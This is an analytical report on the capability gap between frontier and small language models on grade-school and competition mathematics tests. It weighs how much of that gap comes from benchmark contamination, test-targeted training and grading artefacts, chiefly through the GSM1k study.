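# Why frontier language models beat small ones at multi-step mathematics, and how much contamination explains

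## The models, the tests and what contamination would have to explain

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next fragment of text, called a token, well. It answers a mathematics problem the same way it writes everything else, one token at a time.

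Researchers compare models by giving them the same fixed set of questions and counting the correct answers. On GSM8K, a public test of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps, the best models of early 2024 answered more than nine in ten questions correctly. Llama-2-7b, a widely used model with 7 billion parameters, answered about one in six correctly. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, which for 2024 chiefly means GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Small models have up to about 10 billion parameters. The capability gap is the difference in accuracy between a frontier model and a smaller one on the same test.

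The obvious explanation for the gap is that frontier models are better at carrying a calculation through several steps. Another possible explanation is contamination, the presence of a test's own questions or answers, verbatim or lightly reworded, in a model's training data. Public tests are on the web, which is used as training data, so a model can reproduce an answer without working it out. Small models may be contaminated too. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has about half as many parameters as Llama-2-7b but scored 82.5% on GSM8K, close enough to frontier models' scores to raise suspicion.

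These models are now old, and newer tests are harder. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, on which Gemini-3.1-Pro scores 78.4% and GPT-5 scores 69.3%. But *MathNet* draws on two decades of past competitions, so its problems may also have leaked into the models' training data.

### The models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but declined to publish its size, hardware or training data (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). GPT-4o followed in May 2024 (*Hello GPT-4o*, 2024). OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that it matches GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on English text and code. Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024 in three grades: Opus (the strongest), Sonnet and Haiku (*The Claude 3 Model Family*). Anthropic has not published their sizes either, so any claim that frontier models win because they are bigger rests on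 inference.

Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B is a mid-sized model with a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token. Each layer of Mixtral instead has eight parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router network picks two of them for each token and adds up their weighted outputs. The model has 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion on any one token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) found no obvious pattern of experts specializing by topic, apart from a marginal difference on a synthetic mathematics dataset.

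The small models are Llama-2-7b and Phi-3-mini. Llama-2-7b has 7 billion parameters and belongs to the family that Meta released in July 2023 and described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and runs on a phone. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) credits its strength to its training data, a mix of heavily filtered web pages and text written by other language models.

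The developers tested these models under different conditions, which the labels describe. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples before the question so the model can continue the pattern; "5-shot" means five examples and "0-shot" means none. A chain of thought is the set of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. In majority voting, the tester samples several solutions to each problem and keeps the most common answer. The second test in the table, MATH, consists of competition problems.

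| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH | Conditions (GSM8K; MATH) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | not published | 95.0% | 60.1% | 0-shot; 0-shot | Anthropic |
| GPT-4 | not published | 92.0% | 42.5% | 5-shot; 0-shot | OpenAI; Anthropic for MATH |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not published | 88.9% | 38.9% | 0-shot; 0-shot | Anthropic |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 82.5% | 41.3% | 8-shot; 0-shot | Microsoft |
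| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion (13 active) | 64.7% | 11.1% | 8-shot; 0-shot | Microsoft |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion (13 active) | 74.4% | 28.4% | 8-shot, vote of 8; 4-shot, vote of 4 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b | 7 billion | 16.0% | 3.9% | 8-shot, vote of 8; 4-shot, vote of 4 | Jiang and colleagues |

Mixtral appears twice because its score depends so much on who ran the test. Jiang and colleagues also give a third GSM8K figure for it, 58.4% from a 5-shot run, so its scores on that one test span 16 points. Voting raises frontier models' scores too. Claude 3 Opus rises to 73.7% on MATH when Anthropic takes the most common of 32 answers. A ten-point difference between two developers' reports therefore means little. The 76-point gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b is far too large for test conditions to explain, but they could explain the 9.5-point gap between GPT-4 and Phi-3-mini. On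 0-shot MATH those two are practically level, though GPT-4 reaches 52.9% with four examples.

Within a model family, larger models tend to score higher. Jiang and colleagues tested all their models under the same conditions, and the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 16.0%, 34.3% and 69.6% on GSM8K. But Mistral 7B, which is about as large as the smallest Llama 2 model, scored 50.0%. Something other than size accounts for that 34-point difference, and we can't distinguish better training from leaked questions using the scores alone.

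### The tests

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They paid people to write about 8,500 word problems from scratch and asked for variety, so that no two would share a template. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them.

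One of the published samples concerns a Mrs. Lim, who milks her cows twice a day. Yesterday she got 68 gallons in the morning and 82 in the evening; this morning she got 18 fewer than yesterday morning. After selling some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon she has 24 gallons left. What did she earn? The solution runs:

1. This morning's milk: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons.
2. All the milk: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons.
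3. Milk sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons.
4. Revenue: 176 × 3.50 = 616 dollars.

No single step is hard, but a model must choose the right four steps and get all of them right, because one mistake spoils the answer. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it solves a four-step problem about 66% of the time and an eight-step problem about 43% of the time. Modest differences in reliability per step therefore produce large differences in score, which is one way a wide capability gap can arise without contamination.

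Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. One of the three sample problems they print seems to have one. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six; three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 sodas, leaving 14. The published solution adds an extra 3 to the total drunk and arrives at 11. On a test question with an error like this, a model that has memorized the answer key scores higher than one that calculates correctly.

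MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One easy problem gives Tom a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and asks how many different pairs he can choose. Either both marbles are yellow (1 way) or they are two different colors out of the four (6 ways), so the answer is 7. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

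Both tests have an official training part, which developers may use, and a test part, which they should not. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024), GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, and MATH has 7,500 and 5,000. Many researchers run only a 500-problem subset of the MATH test part, MATH-500, to save money. GSM8K's questions did not exist before 2021, but many of MATH's were on competition websites, often with worked solutions, long before they became part of a benchmark. A developer who removes every copy of the MATH files from the training data may therefore still leave in copies of the problems from those websites.

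In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own results and estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to score 80% on GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues did the same for 40% on MATH and got 10<sup>35</sup>. In 2024, Phi-3-mini passed both marks with fewer than 4 × 10<sup>9</sup>. Both forecasts assumed that training methods would stay the same, but the methods changed. The failure of the forecasts is therefore no evidence of cheating, though it does show that parameter count was the wrong thing to extrapolate.

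### From a written solution to a score

Both tests grade only the final answer. For MATH, the model must put its answer in a box, and a script compares it with the official answer after standardizing the notation, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. For GSM8K, a common method is to take the last number in the response as the answer. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used this method in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, after showing each model five solved examples from the training set. They also raised the limit on response length from 256 tokens to 1,000 because the lower limit cut some models off mid-solution.

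Automatic grading can create a gap between large and small models that doesn't reflect their mathematical ability. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025), human graders accepted 81 of 100 GSM8K answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a later small model from Meta, while a standard software package for running such tests accepted 22. The mathematics was mostly correct, but the answers weren't in the format the software required. Small models are worse at keeping to a format, so errors of this kind tend to widen the measured gap. Zhang and colleagues, who used a modified version of the same package, re-extracted badly formatted answers by hand for some of their models and found no major change in their results. It is still worth checking the grader first when a small model scores surprisingly low.

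Cobbe and colleagues point out that a solution with flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Grading by final answer therefore measures correct steps only indirectly, even when there is no contamination.

### Three ways to raise a score without raising general ability

The simplest explanation is contamination, meaning that the test question was in the training data and the model reproduces some or all of the answer from memory.

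In benchmark-targeted training, the developer trains on data made to resemble the test, without the test's own questions. *TinyGSM* (2023) openly reports an example. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo generated word problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions as short programs, and training on them raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 44.6% to 68.2%. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale when it mixed the training parts of GSM8K and MATH into GPT-4's training data. It checked that the GSM8K test part was absent, and advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K as "something in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning". The check looks for exact matches of 50-character strings, so it can miss a reworded copy. A model trained this way has learned to solve problems of a certain type, though the skill may be narrow.

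Selecting a model by its test score can raise the reported score without any special data. Developers save many versions of a model during training and may publish the one that does best on the benchmark, which will be partly due to luck. On a test of 1,319 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the best of ten equally good versions will score about 1.7 points above its true accuracy on average, or less if the versions tend to fail on the same questions. On MATH-500, at 50% accuracy, the same calculation gives about 3.4 points. Selection can therefore explain a few points of a score, but not a gap of dozens of points.

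Zhang and colleagues name leakage, targeted training and selection as likely reasons why some models do better on GSM8K than on fresh problems. *ConStat* (2024), a statistical method for detecting contamination, uses the word for all of them. It counts a score as contaminated if it fails to carry over to reworded questions, to new questions of the same kind, or to other benchmarks for the same skill. By the last standard, the 62.1% that the small model InternLM-2-7b scored on GSM8K is about 19 points too high, with a lower confidence bound of 8 points. This is a reason to be cautious about the score, but it doesn't show whether test questions leaked or the developer merely trained for the test. This report uses "contamination" in its narrow sense and calls the broader quantity "inflation", meaning the part of a model's score on a public test that it would lose on equally hard unseen problems.

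Contamination and lucky selection clearly inflate a score, because neither helps a model answer new questions. Targeted training does help on new questions that copy the old test's style, so no inflation shows there. Some of that benefit may vanish on questions that are equally hard and look different.

### The arithmetic of the gap

A public score is the clean score, the accuracy on equally hard unseen problems, plus inflation. Subtracting the small model's score from the frontier model's gives:

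public gap = clean gap + (frontier inflation − small-model inflation)

Only the difference between the two inflations distorts the gap. Suppose a frontier model scores 92% on a public test and a small model 60%, a public gap of 32 points. These invented scores are compatible with very different clean gaps:

| Case | Frontier inflation | Small-model inflation | Clean scores | Clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
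| Frontier model inflated more | 10 | 2 | 82% and 58% | 24 |
| Small model inflated more | 2 | 10 | 90% and 50% | 40 |
| Both inflated equally | 6 | 6 | 86% and 54% | 32 |

Each case implies a different result on unseen problems of the same difficulty. If contamination inflates the frontier model's score more, the gap on public tests is larger than the real one, and it will narrow on new problems as the frontier model's score falls further. If contamination inflates the small model's score more, the public gap is smaller than the real one and will widen on new problems. If it inflates both equally, both scores will fall and the gap will stay the same. Evidence that frontier models have contaminated training data is therefore not enough to show that their lead is an illusion, unless we also know how much contamination inflates the small models' scores.

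To explain the whole gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b, contamination would have to inflate GPT-4's score by 76 points more than Llama-2-7b's. GPT-4 would then score 16% or less on new grade-school problems. Even if contamination explained only half the gap, GPT-4 would score no more than 54% on them. Contamination could change a comparison most when the public scores are close. Phi-3-mini trails GPT-4 by 9.5 points, so the gap would roughly double if Phi-3-mini's score were inflated by ten points more than GPT-4's, and it would disappear if GPT-4's were inflated by about ten points more than Phi-3-mini's.

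There is also reason to expect the weaker model to gain more from the same leak. Suppose a model can recall the answers to a share *r* of the test, and those questions are no easier or harder for it than the rest. Recall only helps on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so if its clean accuracy is *C*, its inflation is *r*(1 − *C*). With *r* at 20%, a model with a clean accuracy of 90% gains 2 points and a model at 50% gains 10, as in the second row of the table. To produce the first row, the frontier model would have to recall about 56% of the test and the small model about 5%. This is possible, since a larger model may memorize more from a single exposure, and a developer with more data may take in more copies of the test. But the frontier model must be many times more contaminated than the small one before leaked answers exaggerate its lead on the public test by much, and only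 measurement can show whether it is.

### What counts as reasoning

In this report, a model reasons about multi-step mathematics to the extent that it still succeeds on new problems, old problems with new numbers, and problems that take more steps. This definition avoids most of the dispute over what "genuine reasoning" means. New problems rule out recall of the question, and changing the numbers in an old problem rules out recall of the answer. Problems with more steps test whether the model can keep combining steps past the lengths common in its training data.

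Srivastava and colleagues similarly tested models on GSM8K and on sorting lists of random numbers, too few of which could appear in any training set to be useful. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole list was correct. Phi-3.5-mini, the successor to Phi-3-mini, scored 85.5% on GSM8K and averaged 47.3% on sorting. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.5% on GSM8K and averaged 60.1% on sorting. Similar GSM8K scores therefore don't guarantee similar performance on other tasks, but sorting is a different skill from reading a word problem, so the gap doesn't establish that the Phi model's GSM8K score is inflated.

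Success on unseen problems may still be pattern-matching. A model trained on millions of word problems could have a large stock of solution templates, match the milk problem to an old one about gasoline, and substitute the new numbers. It would pass the tests of new problems and new numbers without anything a mathematician would call understanding. This is a good objection, but it weakens as problems require more steps. With four operations to choose from at each step, there are 16 possible sequences for a two-step problem and 65,536 for an eight-step one, before counting the choice of which quantities to combine, so a store of whole solutions soon becomes an implausible explanation. Matching one step at a time remains plausible, but a model that reliably picks the right next step, in problems it has never seen and at lengths it has rarely seen, is doing much of what people ordinarily mean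 by reasoning through a problem. Calling this "success on unseen multi-step problems" instead of reasoning would not change the size of the capability gap.

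## GSM1k: new problems written to match a public test

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models on GSM8K and on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new grade-school problems they had commissioned in the same style. GPT-4 solved 91.1% of GSM8K and 92.3% of the new problems. If contamination produced most of its lead over Llama-2-7b, it would have done badly on problems it had never seen. Most small models did a few points worse on the new problems than on the old ones, so GPT-4's lead over them grew a little.

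A model's overfit drop is its accuracy on a public test minus its accuracy on a matched new test. The drop is a good estimate of how inflated the public score is only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones.

### Writing the problems

Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human-written data, paid annotators in the United States $20 to $25 an hour to write GSM1k. The whole project cost about $180,000. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and then wrote a new one that took a stated number of steps, used only the four basic operations and ended in a positive whole number. Annotators were told not to use chatbots, paraphrase the examples or reuse a setting. In one of the 50 problems Zhang and colleagues printed, Colin starts a dice game with 5 points, wins 6 in the first round and twice as many in the second, and then triples his total in the last round, going from 5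 + 6 + 12 = 23 points to 69.

Zhang and colleagues wanted GSM1k to have the same mix of short and long problems as GSM8K. GSM8K's written solutions put a tag around each calculation, so the researchers counted the tags to estimate the number of steps in each problem and asked the annotators to match the distribution of step counts. They admit that the estimate is rough, since the tags are inconsistent, and that a problem with more steps isn't always harder.

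A second group of annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. The remaining problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so Zhang and colleagues dropped another 170 to match GSM8K's distribution of answer sizes.

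### How well the two tests match

Nineteen annotators who had not written any of the problems tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, against 20% expected from guessing. The standard error for guessing over that many attempts is 1.15 percentage points, so the result is 1.6 standard errors above chance and could easily be luck. If the difference is real, it is consistent with annotators recognizing about 2% of the GSM1k problems and guessing at the rest.

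Problems can look alike and still differ in difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues also timed people. Fourteen annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and annotators under the same conditions solved 4.36 GSM1k problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two tests are comparable and that GSM1k may be slightly easier. But each average covers only about 60 solved problems, and the standard deviations across people were 0.93 and 1.11. With 14 people in each group, the difference of 0.29 problems has a standard error of about 0.39. The check would miss a difference in difficulty large enough to lower a model's score by a few points, which is the size of the drops GSM1k is supposed to measure.

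They also tried GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models that they considered free of GSM8K contamination, and found that both models scored about the same on the two tests. This is weak evidence too, because the largest GPT-2 model solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, and scores that low can't show which test is harder.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for calling two tests equivalent. Models older than the public test must score about the same on both, the questions must be similar in meaning, and neither people nor a trained classifier can be able to tell the two sets apart. A classifier distinguished the 50 published GSM1k questions from GSM8K's slightly but significantly better than chance. However, some of the published questions came from a non-final version of GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues later corrected the list, so the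 classifier may have been tested partly on questions that aren't in the final test. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, proposes running such a classifier on the two complete sets. Accuracy near 50% would confirm the match, and accuracy well above that would add a caveat to every comparison between them.

GSM8K probably contains more faulty questions than GSM1k, because the second round of solving should have removed most of GSM1k's. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions in a random sample of 1,000 GSM8K test problems, a fault rate of 2%. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) put the rate at 5% in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, although they discarded 26 of the 300 questions they examined, or nearly 9%. One discarded question gives the number of cow stalls as ten and later as twenty.

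Faulty questions lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the weak model would have failed most of them anyway. If the share of faulty questions is 2 percentage points higher in GSM8K than in GSM1k, the difference lowers GPT-4's GSM8K score by about 1.8 points and Llama-2-7b's by only about 0.2. This may be why several frontier models score higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K. A model that scores the same on both could still have a GSM8K score inflated by a point or two.

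### Scores on old and new problems

The table shows results under Zhang and colleagues' standard prompt, which puts five random examples from GSM8K's training set before each question. Phi-3-mini-4k is the version of Phi-3-mini that accepts about 4,000 tokens of input. The last two columns give the capability gap between GPT-4 and each of the other models, in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Overfit drop | Gap to GPT-4, GSM8K | Gap to GPT-4, GSM1k |
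|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.8% | 74.8% | 4.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3.0 | 25.1 | 29.3 |
| Llama-2-7b | 14.1% | 11.6% | 2.5 | 77.0 | 80.7 |

GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-7b grew from 77.0 points on the public test to 80.7 on the new problems, so leaked questions explain essentially none of that lead on problems of this kind. If contamination explained even half of the original lead, GPT-4 would have scored about 50% or less on the new problems, but it scored 92.3%.

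Phi-3-mini also keeps almost all of its lead over Llama-2-7b, another small model, on new problems. The lead is 64.7 points on GSM8K and 63.2 on GSM1k. The older Phi-2 has a larger drop, 6.3 points, but still solves 50.4% of GSM1k. Llama-2-70b, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, solves 54.4%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the most overfit models can reason through new problems, though not quite as well as their public scores suggest.

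The gap between Phi-3-mini and GPT-4 changes the most in relative terms, growing from 12.3 points to 17.5, as we would expect if the small model's score were the more inflated of the two. But the change is only 5.2 points, so we need to check whether the prompt, the grader or chance could have produced it.

### Changing the prompt and the grader

Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with an alternative prompt that uses eight fixed examples from outside GSM8K. Most of the examples are very easy, and each ends with a sentence stating the answer. Phi-3-mini-4k's drop shrank from 4.0 points to 0.7, but the drop for Phi-3-mini-128k, the version that accepts longer inputs, grew from 1.1 points to 3.5. The next table shows how the gap to GPT-4 changes from GSM8K to GSM1k under each prompt.

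| Model | Standard prompt | Alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 12.3 → 17.5 (+5.2) | 11.2 → 12.7 (+1.5) |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 15.4 → 17.7 (+2.3) | 10.1 → 14.4 (+4.3) |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 25.1 → 29.3 (+4.2) | 24.0 → 26.5 (+2.5) |
| Llama-2-7b | 77.0 → 80.7 (+3.7) | 77.7 → 79.9 (+2.2) |

The gap is wider on the new problems in all eight comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, since GPT-4's own small rise adds 1.2 points to every figure in the first column and 0.8 to every figure in the second. For the two versions of Phi-3-mini, the gap widens by an average of 3.3 points, which is a better estimate than the 5.2 from one version and one prompt.

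Some other models are far more sensitive to the prompt. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a small model specialized in mathematics, scored 18.7% on GSM8K under the standard prompt and 76.0% under the alternative one. Its drop went from −3.1 points to 6.4. Changing a few examples in the prompt doesn't make a model four times better at arithmetic, so the grader was probably rejecting correct answers under the standard prompt because they were in the wrong format. A drop measured under those conditions mostly reflects the difference in how well the model kept to the format on the two sets of questions.

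Formatting also explains why Claude 3 Opus scores only 80.2% on GSM8K in this experiment, although Anthropic reported 95.0%. When people picked out the final answers by hand, Opus scored 95.5% on GSM8K and 95.2% on GSM1k. *Math*, Scale AI's page of GSM1k results, attributes the jump to the "chattiness" of the model's answers. The ten-point gap between Opus and GPT-4 in the first table is thus due to the way the answers were graded.

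Hand-reading the answers makes the frontier models' scores look slightly more inflated. GPT-4o drops by 1.3 points instead of 0.5, and Opus drops by 0.3 points instead of rising by 2.3. Neither hand-read drop is distinguishable from zero. Zhang and colleagues hand-read answers from 11 models, but the only weak one was CodeLlama 34B, whose drop barely changed (4.7 points by hand, 4.9 by machine). They didn't hand-read the answers of Phi-3-mini, Mixtral or Llama-2-7b, so we can't tell how much of those models' drops comes from formatting.

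The largest reported drop also changed between versions of the paper, from 13% in the first version, from May 2024, to 8% in the final one. An appendix plot in the final version still shows a drop of 10.1 points for Xwin-Math-7B, a mathematics model built on Llama 2, but the results table lists 6.0. The plot may be left over from an earlier run. Zhang and colleagues found that even the choice of examples within one prompt format changed the results considerably. But when they varied the number of examples from one to ten, models from the most overfit families still showed a drop at almost every setting.

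### What chance and difficulty could explain

GSM8K's test part has 1,319 questions and GSM1k has 1,205. For Phi-3-mini-4k under the standard prompt, the standard error of the drop is

√(0.788 × 0.212 / 1,319 + 0.748 × 0.252 / 1,205) = 0.0168,

or about 1.7 points. The drop of 4.0 points is therefore 2.4 standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 points. The widening of the gap to GPT-4 has a standard error of about 2.0 points if the two models' errors are independent. Both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard, so the real uncertainty is somewhat smaller.

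The p-values that Zhang and colleagues report make the drops look more certain than they are. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. They describe their test as two-tailed, meaning it counts differences in both directions, but their numbers match a one-tailed test. They report 0.009 for Phi-3-mini-4k, but the two-tailed value is 0.017. For GPT-4, which did better on the new problems, they report 0.877, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.25.

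With 63 models tested, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of models. After that, only Yi-6B-Chat, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL and Llama-3-8B-Instruct still have a significant drop, and no Phi model does. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-analyses a test that alters GSM8K's problems. In that re-analysis, a correction of this kind raises the p-value of Phi-3.5-mini's 7.6-point drop from 0.013 to 0.25.

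Zhang and colleagues rely more on families of models than on single models, which is the better argument. All six Phi models score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K under the standard prompt, by 3.8 points on average. Under the alternative prompt, five of the six score lower, and the average drop is 2.3 points. However, all six models answered the same questions. If GSM1k is slightly harder than GSM8K, it will be harder for all of them, and testing more models won't remove that error.

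GSM1k may be a little harder than GSM8K. All 16 models that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K under the standard prompt did worse on GSM1k, by 4.3 points on average. If GSM1k isn't harder, all 16 GSM8K scores are inflated. A harder test would lower mid-range scores most, because many of the questions are at the edge of what those models can do, and would barely change GPT-4's. We can model this by lowering every model's log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount, which makes a score *C* fall roughly in proportion to *C*(1 − *C*).

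If difficulty explains the entire 4.3 points, the same shift would cost Phi-3-mini-4k about 3.0 points, Llama-2-7b 2.2 and GPT-4 1.4. GPT-4's lead would then widen by about 1.5 points over Phi-3-mini-4k and 0.7 over Llama-2-7b, even without any inflation. A 2-point excess of faulty questions in GSM8K would add another 0.3 and 1.6 points, bringing the totals to about 1.9 for Phi-3-mini-4k and 2.3 for Llama-2-7b. The lead actually widened by 5.2 and 3.7 points. With a 5-point excess of faulty questions, the two effects together would explain all of the widening over Llama-2-7b.

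Inflation of a few points therefore remains a likely but not certain explanation for Phi-3-mini's drop, and Llama-2-7b's drop is weaker evidence of inflation. The results are much harder to explain if frontier models' scores are the more inflated ones. To hide a large illusory lead, a mismatch between the tests would have to make GSM1k easier for GPT-4 but harder for nearly all the weaker models, and by far more than the few points discussed here.

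### Leaked questions or training for the test

An overfit drop doesn't show what caused the inflation. Zhang and colleagues looked for a sign that models had memorized GSM8K's text. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-likelihood of the whole text. Since models divide text into tokens differently, Zhang and colleagues divided the sum by the number of characters, *c*:

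(1/*c*) Σ log p(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Training on a passage usually raises the probability that a model gives it. If leaked questions cause the drops, models with larger drops should tend to give GSM8K's test questions higher likelihoods. They do, though the link is loose, and each extra point of drop goes with an increase of 0.012 in log-likelihood per character. Over a 300-character problem, this adds up to 3.6, which makes the whole text about 37 times as probable if the logarithms are natural.

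The paper is inconsistent about how strong the relationship is. Its abstract, including in the NeurIPS version, gives "Spearman's r^2=0.36". The main text gives 0.36 as the rank correlation itself, which measures how closely the order of models by drop follows their order by likelihood. The correlation is 0.6 under the first reading and 0.36, with a square of only 0.13, under the second. The second reading fits the other figures better. A correlation of 0.36 across about 36 models would give the reported p-value of 0.03, whereas a correlation of 0.6 would give it with only about 13 models. Zhang and colleagues omit the number from their conference poster and instead report a squared Pearson correlation of 0.26 and a Kendall's τ of 0.29.

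Several models don't fit the pattern at all:

- Mixtral-8x22B has the lowest likelihood of all the models, and Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, a further-trained version of it, has the highest. Their drops are nearly the same, at 2.0 and 2.6 points.
- Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL has one of the largest drops, 7.2 points, but a fairly low likelihood. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those scores passed on information about the correct steps for GSM8K even if the questions themselves never appeared.
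- The Llemma models have high likelihoods and almost no drop. Their developers published the training data and found a very small number of GSM8K examples in it.

Llemma is the most informative case because its training data can be inspected. It shows that leaking a few questions doesn't necessarily inflate a score measurably. It may also expose a weakness in the method, because a model trained on a great deal of mathematics will assign high probability to text in GSM8K's style whether or not the questions were in its training data. The method can't determine whether frontier models are contaminated because, as Haimes and colleagues note, companies such as OpenAI no longer provide the necessary probabilities.

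Because of these outliers, Zhang and colleagues blame targeted training and selection as well as leaked questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with model evaluation, concludes that the results don't separate contamination from other explanations. Braun adds that a model could have adapted to GSM8K's conventions without memorizing any of its questions, in which case removing leaked questions from its training data wouldn't help.

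### Why frontier models show no clear drop

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Frontier models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen GSM8K, or their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully. They lean towards better reasoning because of Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model at the time, which they describe as the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for only that model, so the difference probably lies in the model's ability.

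The argument is sensible, but it rests on one model and a small difference. Mistral Large scores 85.3% on GSM8K and 85.4% on GSM1k, with a 95% margin of about 2.8 points on the difference. Most of the other Mistral models drop by 2.0 to 3.5 points, so much of that range is within the margin. When people read the answers, Mistral Large drops by 1.7 points. Under the alternative prompt, two other Mistral models are also exceptions. Mixtral-8x22B drops by only 0.2 points, and an early version of Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 1.1 points higher on the new problems.

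A simpler reason to expect a small drop in a strong model is that the same leak adds less to a score that is already high. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct fails 37% of GSM1k and drops by 3.0 points. If memorization caused the whole drop, the model had memorized the answers to about 8% of GSM8K. Mistral Large fails only 14.6% of GSM1k, so memorizing the same 8% would raise its score by 1.2 points, which is too little for this experiment to detect. The data fit equally well with a training set that had no leaked questions, for which the expected drop is zero.

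For the same reason, GSM1k provides only limited evidence about GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 fails 7.7% of the new problems, so even if it had memorized a fifth of GSM8K's answers, they would add only about 1.5 points to its score. The experiment shows that contamination barely changes GPT-4's score on GSM8K, but the training data could still be contaminated.

Evidence from another subject makes it less plausible that frontier developers keep all public tests out of their training data. Haimes and colleagues wrote new questions to match part of TruthfulQA, a public test built around common misconceptions, and GPT-4 scored 11.1 points lower on them than on the originals. A model can work out the answer to a word problem but can't work out most facts of this kind, so leaked answers can help more on TruthfulQA. But OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for GSM8K's test questions in particular,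 so the data may have been free of GSM8K's questions but not TruthfulQA's. Both of Zhang and colleagues' explanations could be partly right.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is a partial exception to the general finding. Its April 2024 version drops 3.5 points under the alternative prompt but only 0.5 under the standard one. The May version rises 1.4 points under the alternative prompt. With 63 models and two prompts, one such result is unsurprising.

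Because GSM1k copies GSM8K's style, it also can't show whether a model, frontier or small, was trained specifically for that style of problem. GPT-4 had trained on some of GSM8K's official training problems, so its 92.3% on GSM1k shows only that it can solve unseen grade-school word problems of a familiar kind.

### Release and later scores

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private to stop it from leaking. They promised to publish it under the permissive MIT license once three open models with different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. The paper's code repository, Scale AI's *gsm1k_eval*, mentions only the 95% condition. Scale AI appears to have released the problems early. Its *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face contains a test file that co-author Jeff Da uploaded in about March 2025, and the site lists the dataset as having between 1,000 and 10,000 entries. The license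 field is blank, which may be why Braun described GSM1k as "not redistributable at all" in August 2026.

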